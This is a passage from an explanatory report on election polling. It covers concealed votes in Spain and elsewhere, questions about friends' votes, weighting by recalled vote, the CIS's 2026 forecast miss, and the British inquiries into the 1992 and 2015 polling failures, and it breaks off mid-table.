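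The make-up of the sample also contributed to the miss. It skewed heavily towards people around 50 and included few under 30, and weighting can do little to correct for a group that is barely present. Ten points is therefore best read as an upper limit on the hidden vote in Argentina, and the interviews do not establish a lower limit.

### Who conceals in Spain, and when

Ignacio Urquizu Sancho used different samples before and after the vote to separate shame from indecision. Undecided voters have made up their minds by the time an election is over, but voters who are ashamed of a party may still not want to name it. If the people who avoid the question lean towards one party in both surveys, concealment is the more likely reason.

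In the 257 surveys that Spain's CIS carried out between 1982 and 2004, an average of 32% of respondents did not say how they would vote. From 1982 to early 1993, the main conservative party (the PP or its predecessor) won votes from 16.6% of the electorate, but only 10.5% of respondents had said they would vote for it. Its vote was 1.57 times its declared support, while the Socialists' vote was 0.97 times theirs.

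Urquizu Sancho then estimated a selection model with two linked equations. One uses ideology and interest in politics to predict whether a person answers the question. The other predicts whether the person chooses the party, mainly from past vote and ratings of the leaders. The model also estimates ρ, the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. A negative ρ means that people who are more willing to answer than the model predicts tend to be less likely to support the party than it predicts, so the party's supporters are over-represented among people who don't answer.

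| Election | ρ before the vote | ρ after the vote | Extra conservative support once the model allows for silence, before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −0.88 | −0.77 | 5.7 points |
| 1986 | −0.39 | +0.15 (indistinguishable from zero) | 1.4 points |
| 1989 | −0.28 (indistinguishable from zero) | +0.31 | 1.7 points |

In 1982, seven years after the death of the dictator Francisco Franco, conservative voters were still reluctant to say how they had voted, even after the election. Their party's founder, Manuel Fraga, had been one of Franco's ministers, and many Spaniards saw the party as authoritarian. In 1986 this reluctance disappeared after the election, which suggests that those who had not answered beforehand were undecided. In 1989 the party chose a new leader, José María Aznar, and dropped many of its old symbols. That year its voters were, if anything, more willing than others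 to say how they had voted.

Urquizu Sancho explains the change with the economist Timur Kuran's idea of thresholds. Each person admits to an unpopular view once enough others have, and each admission makes the next one easier. This process, the reverse of the spiral of silence, would make a hidden vote fade within a few elections.

After the 1986 referendum, in which the Socialist government persuaded Spain to stay in NATO, left-wing voters who disliked the result were less likely to say how they would vote. Around the general strike of December 1988, the same was true of past Socialist voters who sympathised with the strikers, and "don't know" answers reached their highest level of the whole period. Urquizu Sancho concludes that these voters were more likely undecided than hiding their vote, since they had a reason to reconsider it.

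In the Basque Country, the armed group ETA was killing Socialist and conservative politicians, and naming either party to a stranger could feel dangerous. In surveys from 1984 and 1986, people who felt Spanish, or as Spanish as Basque, were less likely to state a vote than those who felt mainly Basque. Women and people with less education were also less likely to state one, while town size made little difference. ρ was negative for the Socialists in all six surveys, including one taken after an election, although it was clearly different from zero in only two.

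These estimates have the same weakness as the Estonian turnout model, whose equivalent correlation fell to zero when the researchers loosened their assumptions. Urquizu Sancho warns that whether ρ is significant can depend on the variables in the first equation. The comparison between surveys is more reliable than any single estimate, because a flaw shared by all the models is less likely to create a pattern that appears in 1982 and disappears by 1986.

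### Asking about friends

Another approach is to ask people how others they know will vote. The idea comes from network scale-up, which researchers use to estimate the size of groups that are hard to survey, such as drug users. Each respondent reports how many people they know and how many of those belong to the group. The total number of group members reported, divided by the total number of people known, is the group's estimated share of the population. If 1,000 respondents report knowing a total of 200,000 adults and count 90,000 of them as supporters of A, the estimate is 45%.

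Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, used a simpler version that asks for percentages. Respondents thought of the adult friends, relatives, colleagues and acquaintances they had been in touch with in the past month, then estimated what share of them would vote and what share of those voters would choose each candidate. The researchers asked these questions, along with the usual ones about people's own votes, in two national samples in the United States in 2016 and one in France in 2017.

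| Share of states called correctly, 2016 | Own vote | Friends' votes |
|---|---|---|
| GfK poll, all states | 65% | 67% |
| USC poll, all states | 61% | 77% |
| GfK poll, 11 swing states | 46% | 82% |
| USC poll, 11 swing states | 64% | 73% |

An average of 3,073 state polls called the winner correctly in 90% of all states but only 55% of the swing states. The experiment's samples averaged 27 people per state in one poll and 44 in the other. The results for friends' votes are impressive for such small samples, though with 11 swing states the gap between 64% and 73% is a single state. In France, the questions about friends gave more accurate vote shares in both rounds and predicted turnout much better.

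In the United States, questions about friends predicted the national distribution of votes across all candidates, including minor ones, better than the ordinary questions did, but they did worse on the margin between Clinton and Trump. This counts against the explanation that the questions helped because people may admit more readily that a friend supports Trump than that they do. If that were the reason, the largest improvement should have been on the margin between Clinton and Trump.

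Galesic and colleagues offer two other reasons for the gains. First, each respondent reports on many people, some of whom would never answer a poll. In the GfK survey, the standard error for Clinton's share fell from 1.22 points to 0.78. An ordinary poll would need about 2.4 times as many interviews to achieve this. Second, friends influence one another. In the USC poll, reports about friends had swung to Trump by September, while the same people's own intentions still favoured Clinton. Changes in what people said about their friends also predicted later changes in their own intentions. This is evidence that people were persuaded or drifted towards their friends' views, which can happen without anyone hiding their vote.

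The method can still miss hidden votes, because people who hide a vote from pollsters may hide it from their friends too. People also tend to assume that their friends agree with them. If the sample contains too few supporters of one party, it will usually contain too few of their friends as well.

Later results are mixed. In 2020, the questions about friends and about who would win each state wrongly pointed to a narrow Trump victory in the Electoral College (Galesic and Bruine de Bruin, 2020). Based on the votes counted by then, their average error on the margin across states was still smaller than that of ordinary questions. Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues (2022), in *Asking about Social Circles Improves Election Predictions Even with Many Political Parties*, found that they were also more accurate than ordinary questions in two elections with many parties, where keeping track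 of friends' choices should be harder. The questions cost little and seem worth adding, mostly to enlarge a small sample.

### Where concealment is most likely

The strongest evidence comes from places where naming a party could put people in physical danger, as in the Basque Country, or associate them with a dictatorship that had only just ended, as in Spain in 1982. Urquizu Sancho found hints of similar concealment in Eastern Europe in the 1990s. The Latvian Communist Party won nearly six times its declared support, the highest ratio of any Latvian party. The Bulgarian Socialist Party, successor to the communists, won 1.3 times its declared support, against 1.1 for its main rival. Each ratio is weak evidence on its own, because it also reflects late decisions and other polling errors, and some parties with no communist past had high ratios too.

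In the United States, the evidence suggests that few Trump supporters lied about their vote. A hidden vote of a point or two may have existed in 2016. The best evidence for it comes from phone polls during the primaries, but no study design so far could reliably detect a hidden vote that small. Voters who were undecided in October 2016 leaned towards Trump, so a forecaster who split them evenly would have been wrong whether or not they were hiding their choice. In Argentina, the hidden vote could be anywhere from zero to 10 points.

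Concealment can also fade before pollsters stop correcting for it. In Spain between 1993 and 2004, the PP won 1.12 times its declared support and the Socialists 1.10 times theirs, so the large difference in concealment between the parties in the 1980s had disappeared. A pollster who still adds votes to one Spanish party because its supporters are shy needs evidence from more recent elections.

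## Correcting with recalled votes, and the Spanish test of 2026

Pollsters cannot tell which respondents are hiding a vote, but they can ask everyone whom they voted for last time and compare the answers with the official result. If a party won a third of the vote but only a fifth of the sample recall voting for it, either the sample has too few of its voters or some respondents misreported their past vote. Pollsters can use the recalled vote to guess an undecided respondent's preference, and they can weight the whole sample so that recalled votes match the last result.

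### Sending the undecided back to their old party

Someone who says "don't know" but recalls voting Conservative last time is more likely than most people to vote Conservative. After the British polls failed at the 1992 general election, the polling firm ICM began assigning some respondents who would not name a party to the party they recalled voting for. The idea drew partly on the spiral of silence, since a quiet supporter's last vote helps predict the next one.

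The rule assumes that undecided people return to their old party. If they switch parties or stay at home, the rule adds votes that the old party does not receive. Assigning only half of the undecided people to their old party reduces this error, but also halves the benefit when the assumption holds.

The rule also carries any imbalance in the sample into the estimate. In the last survey that Spain's CIS published before the general election of 29 November 2026, 39.8% of respondents recalled voting for the Socialist PSOE in 2023 and 20.4% for the conservative PP, according to *Tezanos deja la presidencia del CIS después de ocho años de controversia* (Rey, 2026). Suppose that 11.7% of the former PSOE voters and 7.3% of the former PP voters were undecided, the rates that Elia reported for the CIS's November interviews. A sample of 1,000 would then include 47 undecided former PSOE voters and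 15 undecided former PP voters, and assigning them all to their old parties would add 3.2 points to the PSOE's lead.

In 2023, however, the PSOE had won 31.7% of the vote and the PP 33.05%. If the sample had matched that result, the same rates would give 37 undecided former PSOE voters and 24 undecided former PP voters, and the rule would add only 1.3 points. More than half of the boost comes from the make-up of the sample, not from indecision, so a pollster who uses both corrections should fix the sample first.

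### Weighting the sample to the last result

Suppose a party won 28% at the last election, but only 20% of the sample recall voting for it. 90% of those will vote for it again, and 5% of everyone else will vote for it too. The raw figure for the party is 20 × 0.90 + 80 × 0.05, or 22%.

To match the last result, the pollster counts each person who recalls backing the party as 28/20, or 1.4 people, and everyone else as 72/80, or 0.9. The party's figure becomes 28 × 0.90 + 72 × 0.05, or 28.8%. Let R be the party's actual share last time, r its recalled share, s its support among people who recall voting for it, and t its support among the rest. Then

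weighted figure − raw figure = (R − r)(s − t)

In the example, that is 0.08 × 0.85, or 6.8 points. Weighting moves the forecast a lot when the recall gap is wide and people mostly stick to their old party, but hardly at all when the last vote is a poor predictor of the next one.

Whether 28.8% is better than 22% depends on the missing 8 points, meaning the eight voters in every hundred who backed the party last time but do not appear in the sample as having done so. The table gives the party's true support under five explanations. (Undecided respondents stay in the totals.)

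| Why only 20% recall voting for the party | Raw figure | Weighted figure | True support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other voters did not answer the poll | 22% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| They answered, and hide both their last vote and their next | 22% | 28.8% | 29.2% |
| They answered, hide their last vote, but state their next one honestly | 28.8% | 34.9% | 28.8% |
| They answered, have left the party, and now deny having backed it | 22% | 28.8% | 22% |
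| Half of them did not answer, and half have left and deny it | 22% | 28.8% | 24.8% |

Weighting by recalled vote works when the party's voters are missing from the sample or are present but hide their support. It overstates the party's support by 7 points when those voters have left the party and no longer report having voted for it. In four of the five cases the pollster sees the same answers, although the party's true support ranges from 22% to 29%. Only the third case can be detected from the answers, because an unusually high 13.5% of the people who do not recall voting for the party now say they will vote for it.

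Pollsters' reasons for weighting on recalled votes have changed. *Vote Recall and Analytical Distortions* (Alaminos and Alaminos-Fernández, 2025) reports that American pollsters often corrected their forecasts this way until the 1960s and 1970s, then stopped because it caused problems. Spanish pollsters adopted the method in the mid-1980s to correct for concealment. Most commercial firms in Spain now treat it as an ordinary adjustment for who is in the sample, much like weighting by age. American pollsters have also returned to weighting on past vote or party. The calculation is the same for either purpose, so weighting can be justified even when the pollster's reason for it is mistaken.

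### How recalled votes drift

A recalled vote, unlike age or sex, may depend on how respondents feel about the government. Researchers can measure this by asking a panel how they voted soon after an election and again years later. Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, summarise Dutch, Canadian, French and Norwegian panels of this kind. Recalled votes shifted towards the party that people now preferred, mostly because of the least engaged and least stable voters. Embarrassment played a smaller part. In the Norwegian panels, voters who had switched parties misremembered their earlier vote at several times the rate of loyal voters, mostly in favour of the party they had moved to.

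Weighting fails under this explanation. People who have left a party are the most likely to forget that they voted for it, so a party that has lost support will show a recall gap even in a perfect sample. The pollster then closes the gap by giving more weight to the people who stayed.

Alaminos and Alaminos-Fernández list other ways people misremember their votes. Some name the party they have voted for most often, even if they chose another last time. Others report an older vote as their latest. Both errors favour parties with a long-standing following over newer ones.

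A firm with a standing panel can avoid much of this by recording each member's vote in the days after an election and using that answer from then on. Firms that draw a fresh sample for every poll have to rely on respondents' memories of how they voted.

#### Trump's disappearing voters

Nuttycombe and Foley work for State Navigate, the American firm whose Wisconsin primary poll Morris examined. They argue that a disproportionate number of Donald Trump's 2024 voters no longer admit to having voted for him, mainly younger, non-white and less regular voters who dislike his performance in office. In the panels they studied, these people usually said they had not voted or had chosen a third party, and seldom claimed to have voted for Kamala Harris.

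The paper puts the resulting error at about 2 points "in favor of Democrats" in an ordinary poll of House voting intention, or 1 point on a more cautious estimate from one polling firm's data. This means that Democrats do better on election day than the poll predicted. If too few respondents recall voting for Trump, a pollster who weights to the 2024 result gives more weight to those who do. These respondents are his loyal supporters, so the poll becomes too Republican. The paper also concludes that polls which published a recalled vote that autumn probably leaned too conservative.

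A small drift in recalled votes can produce an error of that size. Suppose 2.5 in every 100 voters backed Trump, now deny it, and prefer the Democrats by 70% to 30%. Weighting to the 2024 result in effect replaces them with 2.5 people who still say they voted for Trump and who prefer Republicans by 95% to 5%. This moves the margin toward Republicans by 2.5 × (0.40 + 0.90), a little over 3 points.

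State Navigate has a stake in this argument because it usually does not weight its own polls by recalled vote. The estimate had the right direction for the 2026 midterms, in which Democrats beat their polls. But 1 or 2 points would be less than half of the average miss in Pew's first review. The authors add that a large non-response bias among Republicans could cancel the effect, and Keeter found that Republicans were less likely to answer that year.

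Nuttycombe and Foley's account of the 2025 governor's race in Virginia shows a larger problem with the method. On average, the recalled vote that pollsters reported was in line with Virginia's 2024 result. In the exit poll, people who voted in 2025 recalled backing Harris by 11.7 points. Nuttycombe and Foley estimate that they had really backed her by about 11.2, so false recall accounts for only half a point. But by their figures, that electorate had favoured Harris by about 5.4 points more than the state as a whole did in 2024, because many Trump voters stayed at home in 2025.

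Weighting to the last result therefore also assumes that the last election's voters will turn out again in the same proportions. In Virginia, that assumption caused roughly ten times as much error as people misremembering their past votes.

### Spain's missing conservatives

Spain has no public voting records, so its pollsters rely more on recalled votes than American pollsters do, and the dispute over how to interpret them has reached parliament. Alaminos and Alaminos-Fernández compared the July 2023 election result with the votes recalled by people who said they had voted in it, using 15 monthly CIS surveys from November 2023 to February 2025.

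| Party | Average recalled share minus actual share |
|---|---|
| PSOE | +0.5 points |
| Sumar (left-wing coalition) | −0.5 |
| PP | −8.2 |
| Vox | −3.1 |

The gaps for the PP and Vox are too large to be chance, though those for the PSOE and Sumar could be. Alaminos and Alaminos-Fernández conclude that the conservatives were in the sample but told the interviewer that they could not remember or would not say how they had voted, and that the CIS did not interview too many left-wing voters.

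They also tracked how these answers changed from month to month. When more people declined to reveal their 2023 vote, recall of the PP vote fell in the same month and the next, and no other party showed a significant link like this. Concealment also rose one or two months before the intention to vote for Vox did. They infer that many of the people concealing their vote were former PP voters moving to Vox or back, who had decided to vote for the right but had not decided on a party. This differs from the concealment that Urquizu Sancho found in 1982, when conservatives were embarrassed by their association with the recent dictatorship.

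They therefore argue against weighting the whole sample by recalled vote. This changes every figure in the survey, including answers about housing or the economy, based on a memory that shifts with opinion. It also destroys useful evidence, because the weighted recalled vote always equals the last result and can no longer show who is having second thoughts. They object less to using recalled votes inside a forecasting model, where the effect stays within the forecast. The CIS itself does this in one-third of the scenarios its model combines.

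Both authors have ties to the CIS. According to Alaminos and Alaminos-Fernández (2026), in *Informe técnico de la estimación del Estudio ECIS 3540*, Antonio Alaminos devised the CIS's forecasting model in 2019 with José Félix Tezanos, a sociologist and PSOE member who was already its president. Antonio Alaminos-Fernández works at the CIS, and the 2025 article appeared in its journal. The argument should still be judged on the data, which are public.

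#### Is there an excess of Socialist voters?

The claim that the left was not over-represented depends on how the silent respondents are counted. Together, the main parties' recalled shares fell about 11 points short of their combined vote. Most of the missing points are presumably people who would not or could not name a party, a category that election results don't have. If all of these people were conservatives, concealment would explain the whole gap and the PSOE's share would be about right. But if they had voted like everyone else in the sample, the PSOE's share would be about 36% and the PP's about 28%, and the sample would have too many Socialists and too few conservatives.

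The ratio of PSOE to PP votes avoids this problem, though it is not conclusive either. For every 100 people who recalled voting for the PP, about 127 recalled voting for the PSOE, whereas the PSOE actually received 96 votes for every 100 cast for the PP.

The month-to-month correlations are only weak evidence of concealment. They come from 16 points in time, including one the authors had to interpolate because there was no August survey, and they tested 15 time lags for each pair of series. The typical correlation was about 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.25. Two series that both trend over 15 months can also correlate at that level without being connected, and PP recall and Vox support could easily have had opposite trends.

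Several pollsters and academics told the Senate's committee of inquiry into Tezanos's management that the CIS had to correct its samples, but some of their evidence was faulty. Ismael Crespo compared the PSOE's 31.2% recalled share with the 20.9% of the electoral roll that had voted for it and found an excess of 10.3 points. Alaminos and Alaminos-Fernández rightly object that 31.2% was a share of the people who said they had voted, so it should be compared with the PSOE's 31.7% of votes cast. El Español's *La última estafa del CIS* (November 2026) compared a recalled share of 37.4% with an "actual" 22.4%, which also looks like a share of the whole roll. Measured against votes cast, the excess was about 6 points instead of 15.

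Comparing both figures as shares of all adults does not fully solve the problem, because too many people claim to have voted. Suppose turnout was 67% and two parties each won 30% of the vote, or 20% of all adults. If 85% of a sample claim to have voted and they split in the same way, 25.5% of the sample will recall voting for each party. Both parties then look over-represented by more than 5 points, which Alaminos and Alaminos-Fernández rightly call an analytical artefact. But over-claiming of this sort inflates every party by the same proportion, so it cannot explain why the PSOE's recalled vote matched its result while the PP's was a quarter too low.

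#### Do conservatives hang up on the CIS?

One explanation for a real shortage of conservatives in the sample is that they distrust the CIS because a Socialist runs it. Félix Requena told the senators that conservatives hang up when the CIS calls, while government supporters are more willing to talk. Rey reports the same explanation as a vicious circle, since the distorted sample then increases the distrust.

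Alaminos and Alaminos-Fernández reply that the CIS commissioned several private firms to repeat its surveys with the same design, and that the results did not differ significantly after allowing for the effect of the institute's name. They add that some opponents of the government welcome a call from the CIS as a chance to complain. That may be true of some people, but there is no estimate of how many.

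Private polls provide better evidence. The firm 40dB interviews people online, without a phone call or any mention of the CIS. In its *Barómetro Mensual* (2025) for December 2025, 583 of 2,000 respondents recalled voting for the PSOE and only 418 for the PP, or 139 PSOE voters for every 100 PP voters. The shortage of people who recall voting PP therefore also appears outside the CIS's polls, so distrust of the institute cannot be the only cause.

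Vox, by contrast, was not short of voters in the 40dB sample, where 271 people recalled voting for it. That was 65 for every 100 who recalled voting for the PP, compared with 37 for every 100 in the actual 2023 result. This could be because former PP voters who had moved to Vox misremembered voting for it in 2023, or because online panels attract more Vox supporters.

Joaquín Arango, who ran the CIS in the early 1990s, took a middle position before the senators. He said recalled vote is the usual tool for correcting a biased sample, but it "alone is not enough", because political trends distort what people remember.

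### The forecast for 29 November 2026

The CIS published its final estimate on 23 November, the last day on which Spanish law allowed new polls, as RTVE's *El CIS estima que el PSOE ganará las elecciones* (2026) notes. It put the PSOE at 34.4% and the PP at 24.7%. In the provisional count, the PSOE won 28.87% and the PP 32.53%, according to Maldita.es' *El peor CIS prelectoral de la historia* (2026). The institute had forecast a PSOE lead of 9.7 points, and the PP won by 3.7, so the error on the margin was 13.4 points. (Some newspapers put the PP at 32.9%, which would make the error slightly larger.)

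Maldita.es, a fact-checking organisation, compared every final CIS estimate since 2000 with the result. The 2026 estimate overstated the PSOE by 5.53 points, exceeding the previous record of 4.20 from November 2019. It understated the PP by 7.83 points, more than double the previous record of 3.81 from June 2016. Tezanos took over two years after that 2016 election, so the CIS had also underestimated the PP under earlier management.

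Other analysts had reworked the CIS's data before the vote, so they could not have adjusted their methods to fit the result. El Electoral's *Reestimación a partir de datos del CIS (nov-26)* (2026) used the October survey of more than 45,000 interviews and took into account recalled vote and, for people without a stated preference, the party they felt closest to. Ateneo del Dato recalculated the final survey and also ran its own poll. Aduriz and Díez's *El PP gana por la mínima al PSOE* (2026) reports the poll's figures.

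| Estimate | PSOE | PP | PSOE's lead | Error on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIS, October interviews | 33.3% | 25.5% | +7.8 | +11.5 |
| El Electoral, from the same interviews | 29.9% | 28.2% | +1.7 | +5.4 |
| CIS, final survey | 34.4% | 24.7% | +9.7 | +13.4 |
| Ateneo del Dato's own last poll | 30.8% | 32.1% | −1.3 | +2.4 |
| **Result** | **28.87%** | **32.53%** | **−3.7** | |

El Electoral's recalculation removed about half of the October error without new interviews. Six days before the vote, *Un cálculo alternativo del CIS da empate técnico a PP y PSOE* (Aduriz and Jara, 2026) reported that Ateneo del Dato's recalculation of the final survey turned a PSOE lead of nearly ten points into a technical tie, with 124 seats for the PP and 117 for the PSOE. Unlike the CIS's own estimates, both recalculations gave the PP and Vox a joint majority, which the two parties went on to win.

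The private firms, which mostly correct for recalled vote, did much better than the CIS. Otero (2026), in *La encuesta de Gesop para Prensa Ibérica fue la más certera*, ranks Gesop's poll first, with an average error of about half a point. El Español (2026) ranks its own pollster, SocioMétrica, first with an error of 1.02, so the two newspapers evidently measured accuracy differently. Apart from the CIS, only SW Demoscopia projected that the PP and Vox would fall short of a majority, and it also overestimated the PSOE.

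The newspaper El País reviewed the polls published during the campaign and found that the CIS had overstated the left more than any other pollster, according to Maldita.es. Kiko Llaneras, who analyses polls for the paper, said that the private polls, unlike the CIS, had the balance between left and right roughly correct.

#### The part that recalled votes did not fix

El Electoral's corrected estimate still put the PP at 28.2%, more than 4 points below its result of 32.53%. El Electoral assumed that 68% of the PP's 2023 voters would vote for the party again, which accounts for 22.5 points, with the remaining 5.7 coming from other voters. If support from other voters stayed the same, and ignoring changes in turnout, 81% of the PP's 2023 voters would have had to return for the party to reach that result.

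Some of them may have come back during November. But weighting by recalled vote may also have introduced an error. It corrects the number of former PP voters in the sample by giving more weight to those who answered the CIS and admitted having voted PP, and they may have been less loyal to the party than PP voters who did not.

The correction worked less well for the split among right-wing parties than for the split between left and right. El Electoral raised Vox from the CIS's 18.4% to 20.6%, and estimated that 21% of the PP's 2023 voters were switching to Vox. After the election, Órfão and Sánchez (2026), in *¿Acertaron las encuestas este 29N?*, concluded that the polls had been more accurate than before for the PP and the PSOE but had overstated Vox's support. The correction therefore probably moved the October estimate for Vox in the wrong direction.

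This pattern is easy to explain if few Spaniards cross between left and right while many move between the PP and Vox. A past vote for the PP predicts fairly well which side someone will vote for, but is a much weaker guide to which party. The pattern also gives some support to Alaminos and Alaminos-Fernández's idea that a pool of voters had settled on the right without settling on a party. That pool may well have existed, but more of its members seem to have voted for the PP than the polls predicted.

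Turnout was the highest since 1982, according to Órfão and Sánchez, and weighting by recalled vote helps little with people who did not vote last time, because they have no previous party choice to use. The pollster has to decide how many of them to include. The usual guide is the share who admit to having abstained, which is too low because other abstainers claim to have voted.

#### Hiding or missing

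The size of the CIS's error, and the improvement when others reworked the same interviews, show that its samples had too few conservative voters and that this could be corrected. The CIS's model does use past vote in some of its scenarios, but this corrected far too little.

The result also largely rules out the explanation that the gap in PP recall came from people who had left the party and were denying they had voted for it. In that case, the PP should have finished well below its 2023 share, roughly where the CIS put it, but it finished within about half a point of the 33.05% it won in 2023. Unless the PP lost a large part of its old vote and replaced it almost exactly with new supporters, most of the people missing from its recalled vote were still PP voters.

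The result is consistent with these voters being missing from the sample or being in it but concealing their votes. In the table of five explanations, voters who do not answer and voters who conceal everything produce the same raw figure and nearly the same true one, and weighting corrects for either.

The PSOE's recalled vote is a better clue, because a PP voter who refuses to say how he voted lowers the PP's recalled share but adds nobody to the PSOE's. In the final CIS sample, 39.8% recalled voting for the PSOE, about 8 points above its actual share. Concealment on the right could produce that figure only if the CIS calculated it among people who named a party, and even then a fifth of all the voters in the sample would have had to hide their vote, nearly all of them from the right. A simpler explanation is that the sample contained too many Socialists.

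Drift can account for part of the excess. El Electoral estimated that the PSOE was attracting 24% of Sumar's 2023 voters, and Sumar had won about 12% of the vote. If everyone who switched now remembered voting PSOE, they would add about 3 points to its recalled share. The other 5 or so points would still suggest that the sample had too many PSOE voters.

The main finding of the 2025 article also no longer held. In that article, the PSOE's recalled vote matched its result up to February 2025. By November 2026 it was far too high, and the gap for the PP had widened from 8 points to more than 12. The evidence therefore favours missing voters as the explanation, but some concealment remains possible. To settle the question, the CIS would need either a panel whose members reported their vote soon after the 2023 election or a record of who refused to take part.

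#### The opposite error in 2023

Private pollsters did less well at the general election of July 2023, when they generally overstated the PP. The CIS came closest to the PSOE's result, but López (2026), in *¿El CIS fue quien más acertó en 2023?*, finds that it was not the most accurate across the four main parties.

Over-correction could have caused this error. If some people who no longer recalled voting for the right had in fact left it, firms that gave more weight to those who did recall it would have overestimated its vote. A late swing to the PSOE would have produced the same error, and is hard to rule out because the last legal polls in Spain appear several days before the vote. Whatever the cause, the method that helped in 2026 did not prevent the error in 2023.

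The CIS had a good figure for the PSOE in 2023, but its overall record is poor. *Encuestas electorales* (Zambrano, 2026), published before the 2026 vote, reports on an analysis of nine elections since 2019 in which GAD3, SocioMétrica and Sigma Dos came closest to the results and the CIS came last. Gutiérrez (2026), in *¿Cómo afecta el CIS al promedio de RTVE?*, calculated that in the year to October 2026, including the CIS lowered the PP by almost a point in the polling average of the public broadcaster RTVE and raised the PSOE by 0.64. This moved the margin between them by about 1.6 points in the wrong direction. Giving the CIS more weight because of its success with the PSOE in 2023 would have made the 2026 average worse.

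## What official inquiries into polling failures found

The Spanish result of 2026 left some doubt about whether the missing conservatives had hidden their votes from the CIS or never taken its calls. British and American pollsters have faced the same question after several polling failures, and their professional bodies have held formal inquiries. Investigators can usually get the pollsters' raw interviews, so they can test several explanations on the same data.

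### 1992 and the "shy Tories"

The final polls before the British general election of 1992 put Labour narrowly ahead, but the Conservatives won by more than 7 points. Sturgis, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Report of the Inquiry into the 2015 British general election opinion polls*, calculate that the 1992 polls missed the margin by an average of 9.2 points, the worst performance at any British general election from 1945 to 2015.

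The Market Research Society, the professional body for British researchers, investigated and concluded in a 1994 report that the samples were part of the problem. Pollsters used quota sampling, in which interviewers look for a set number of people of each type, such as each age group. This fails if the people at home when the interviewer calls vote differently from others of the same type. Most firms had also taken their quotas from a 1990 readership survey that turned out to disagree in places with the 1991 census.

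The Society also blamed late swing, which it defined broadly to include voters who switched parties, voters who moved from "don't know" to a party, and differences between the parties in how many supporters said they would vote and then didn't. Its finding on turnout is therefore part of its finding on late swing, and is hard to compare with the turnout findings of later inquiries.

"Shy Tories", Conservatives who would not tell a pollster how they intended to vote, became the best-known explanation, but the Society attributed only about 2 points of the error to them. It also noted that the exit polls had understated the Conservative lead. Neither abstention nor a late change of mind could explain that error, because people leaving a polling station have already voted. It could be explained by Conservatives refusing to talk to exit pollsters or misleading them.

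Researchers re-interviewed people after the election and found that those who had not named a party beforehand had disproportionately voted Conservative. In their review of polling errors, *The Twilight of the Polls?*, Prosser and Mellon (2018) point out that these people may have been shy or decided late, and that researchers disputed how many had lied.

Pollsters acted on the shy-Tory explanation anyway. They began weighting by past vote and reallocating people who did not name a party, as ICM did with its rule for undecided respondents. Sturgis and colleagues judge that these changes mostly corrected the Conservative share at the next four elections. In 2015, polls underestimated the Conservatives again.

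### The Sturgis inquiry into 2015

On average, the final polls in May 2015 put the Conservatives and Labour level on 34%. The Conservatives won by 37.8% to 31.2%, and none of the nine member firms of the British Polling Council, the pollsters' association, had put them more than a point ahead. The polls were accurate for the smaller parties, with average errors of 1.0 to 1.4 points.

The Council and the Market Research Society asked Patrick Sturgis, a professor of research methodology, to lead an inquiry. None of its nine members had been responsible for polls at that election. All nine firms gave the panel raw data from their first, penultimate and final campaign polls. The panel could reproduce every published final estimate, which ruled out calculation errors. Six firms had also re-interviewed their respondents after the election, and five of those datasets were usable.

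#### Late swing and concealment

If voters had moved to the Conservatives at the last moment, the party's lead should have grown when the same people were re-interviewed. It grew by 1.8 points on average, or by 0.6 points when larger samples were given more weight. Among only the people from the final polls, it shrank by 0.4 points. Sturgis and colleagues concluded that late swing explained at most about 1 point of the polls' error of more than 6 points.

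The re-interviews also limit how much of the miss could come from people who lied before the election and told the truth afterwards. These people give the same pair of answers as people who changed their minds, and there was little switching. The re-interviews could not detect shy Conservatives who lied both times, but two face-to-face surveys carried out soon after the election, the British Election Study and the British Social Attitudes survey, had the Conservatives ahead by 7 and 6 points. For concealment to explain the miss, Conservatives would have had to lie to pollsters after the election, often on an anonymous online form, and then tell the truth to an interviewer in their home a month or two later.

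Some commentators had taken the Conservatives' lead on leadership and the economy as a sign of shy Tories, because it did not fit a tied race. The panel's simpler explanation was that voters could prefer David Cameron to Labour's Ed Miliband without planning to vote for Cameron's party. Only about half of respondents intended to vote for one of the two main parties, and supporters of other parties rated Cameron higher, at 4.1 on a ten-point scale against 3.3 for Miliband.

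#### Turnout weights

The firms' turnout weights were poor. Most firms based them on people's own estimates of how likely they were to vote, and those who expressed some doubt voted far more often than their weights implied. Checks against official records suggested that about 90% of those with a weight of 1, meaning they were treated as certain to vote, had voted.

Fixing the weights would have made little difference, however. The panel recalculated the final polls using only people who later said they had voted, as if each firm had known who would turn out. The estimated Conservative lead then ranged from −2.1 to +0.5 points across the firms, compared with −2.7 to +0.7 originally.

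Labour supporters may have overstated their turnout more than Conservative supporters, but the evidence was slight. In the British Election Study, 12% of those who said they had voted Labour had no record of voting, against 8% of those who said they had voted Conservative. Removing everyone without a voting record would have added 1.6 points to the Conservative lead, but the difference could be due to chance. YouGov's check against the records found a small difference in the opposite direction.

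#### Unrepresentative samples

Sturgis and colleagues concluded that the main cause was unrepresentative samples, with too many Labour supporters and too few Conservatives even after weighting. They reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations, which is a risky way to identify a cause, but they also had direct evidence. Two face-to-face surveys that chose addresses at random and returned to them repeatedly were more accurate than the polls, and 56% and 51% of eligible people took part in them. The surveys might have been more accurate because people like to say they backed the winner, but when pollsters re-interviewed their own respondents after the election, the votes they reported still did not show a clear Conservative lead.

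Postal voters provide another test, because someone who has already voted cannot stay at home or change their mind. Errors in the turnout model or a late swing therefore cannot explain a miss among them. The four firms that identified these voters found the parties tied on 35%. In the British Election Study, the Conservatives led among postal voters by 45% to 29%, so the miss in this group was larger than the overall miss.

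The exact fault in the samples was harder to identify. In the three polls that recorded exact ages, too many of the respondents aged 65 and over were under 70, and apparently none were 90 or older. But the Conservatives' lead was almost the same among those aged 65 to 74 and those over 74, so this had little effect on the estimates. Sturgis and colleagues doubted that any single missing variable would explain the error. They noted that the error might be impossible to correct if how people vote directly affects whether they respond to polls.

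*Why Did the Polls get it wrong in the 2015 General Election?* (2016), a critique of the inquiry, contrasts the polls with the exit poll, which was accurate and interviewed only people who had voted. This contrast fits a turnout problem and the panel's explanation equally well, because exit pollsters also choose their respondents differently, by approaching people outside polling stations.

### Missing non-voters

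The political scientists Jonathan Mellon and Christopher Prosser, who worked on the British Election Study, proposed a more specific fault. They argued that the polls contained too few non-voters, and that weighting then turned this shortage into an error in vote shares. Prosser and Mellon's review explains this with an invented country in which half of the people are old and half are young:

| Per 100 people | Old | Young | Total |
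|---|---|---|---|
| Vote Conservative | 30 | 5 | 35 |
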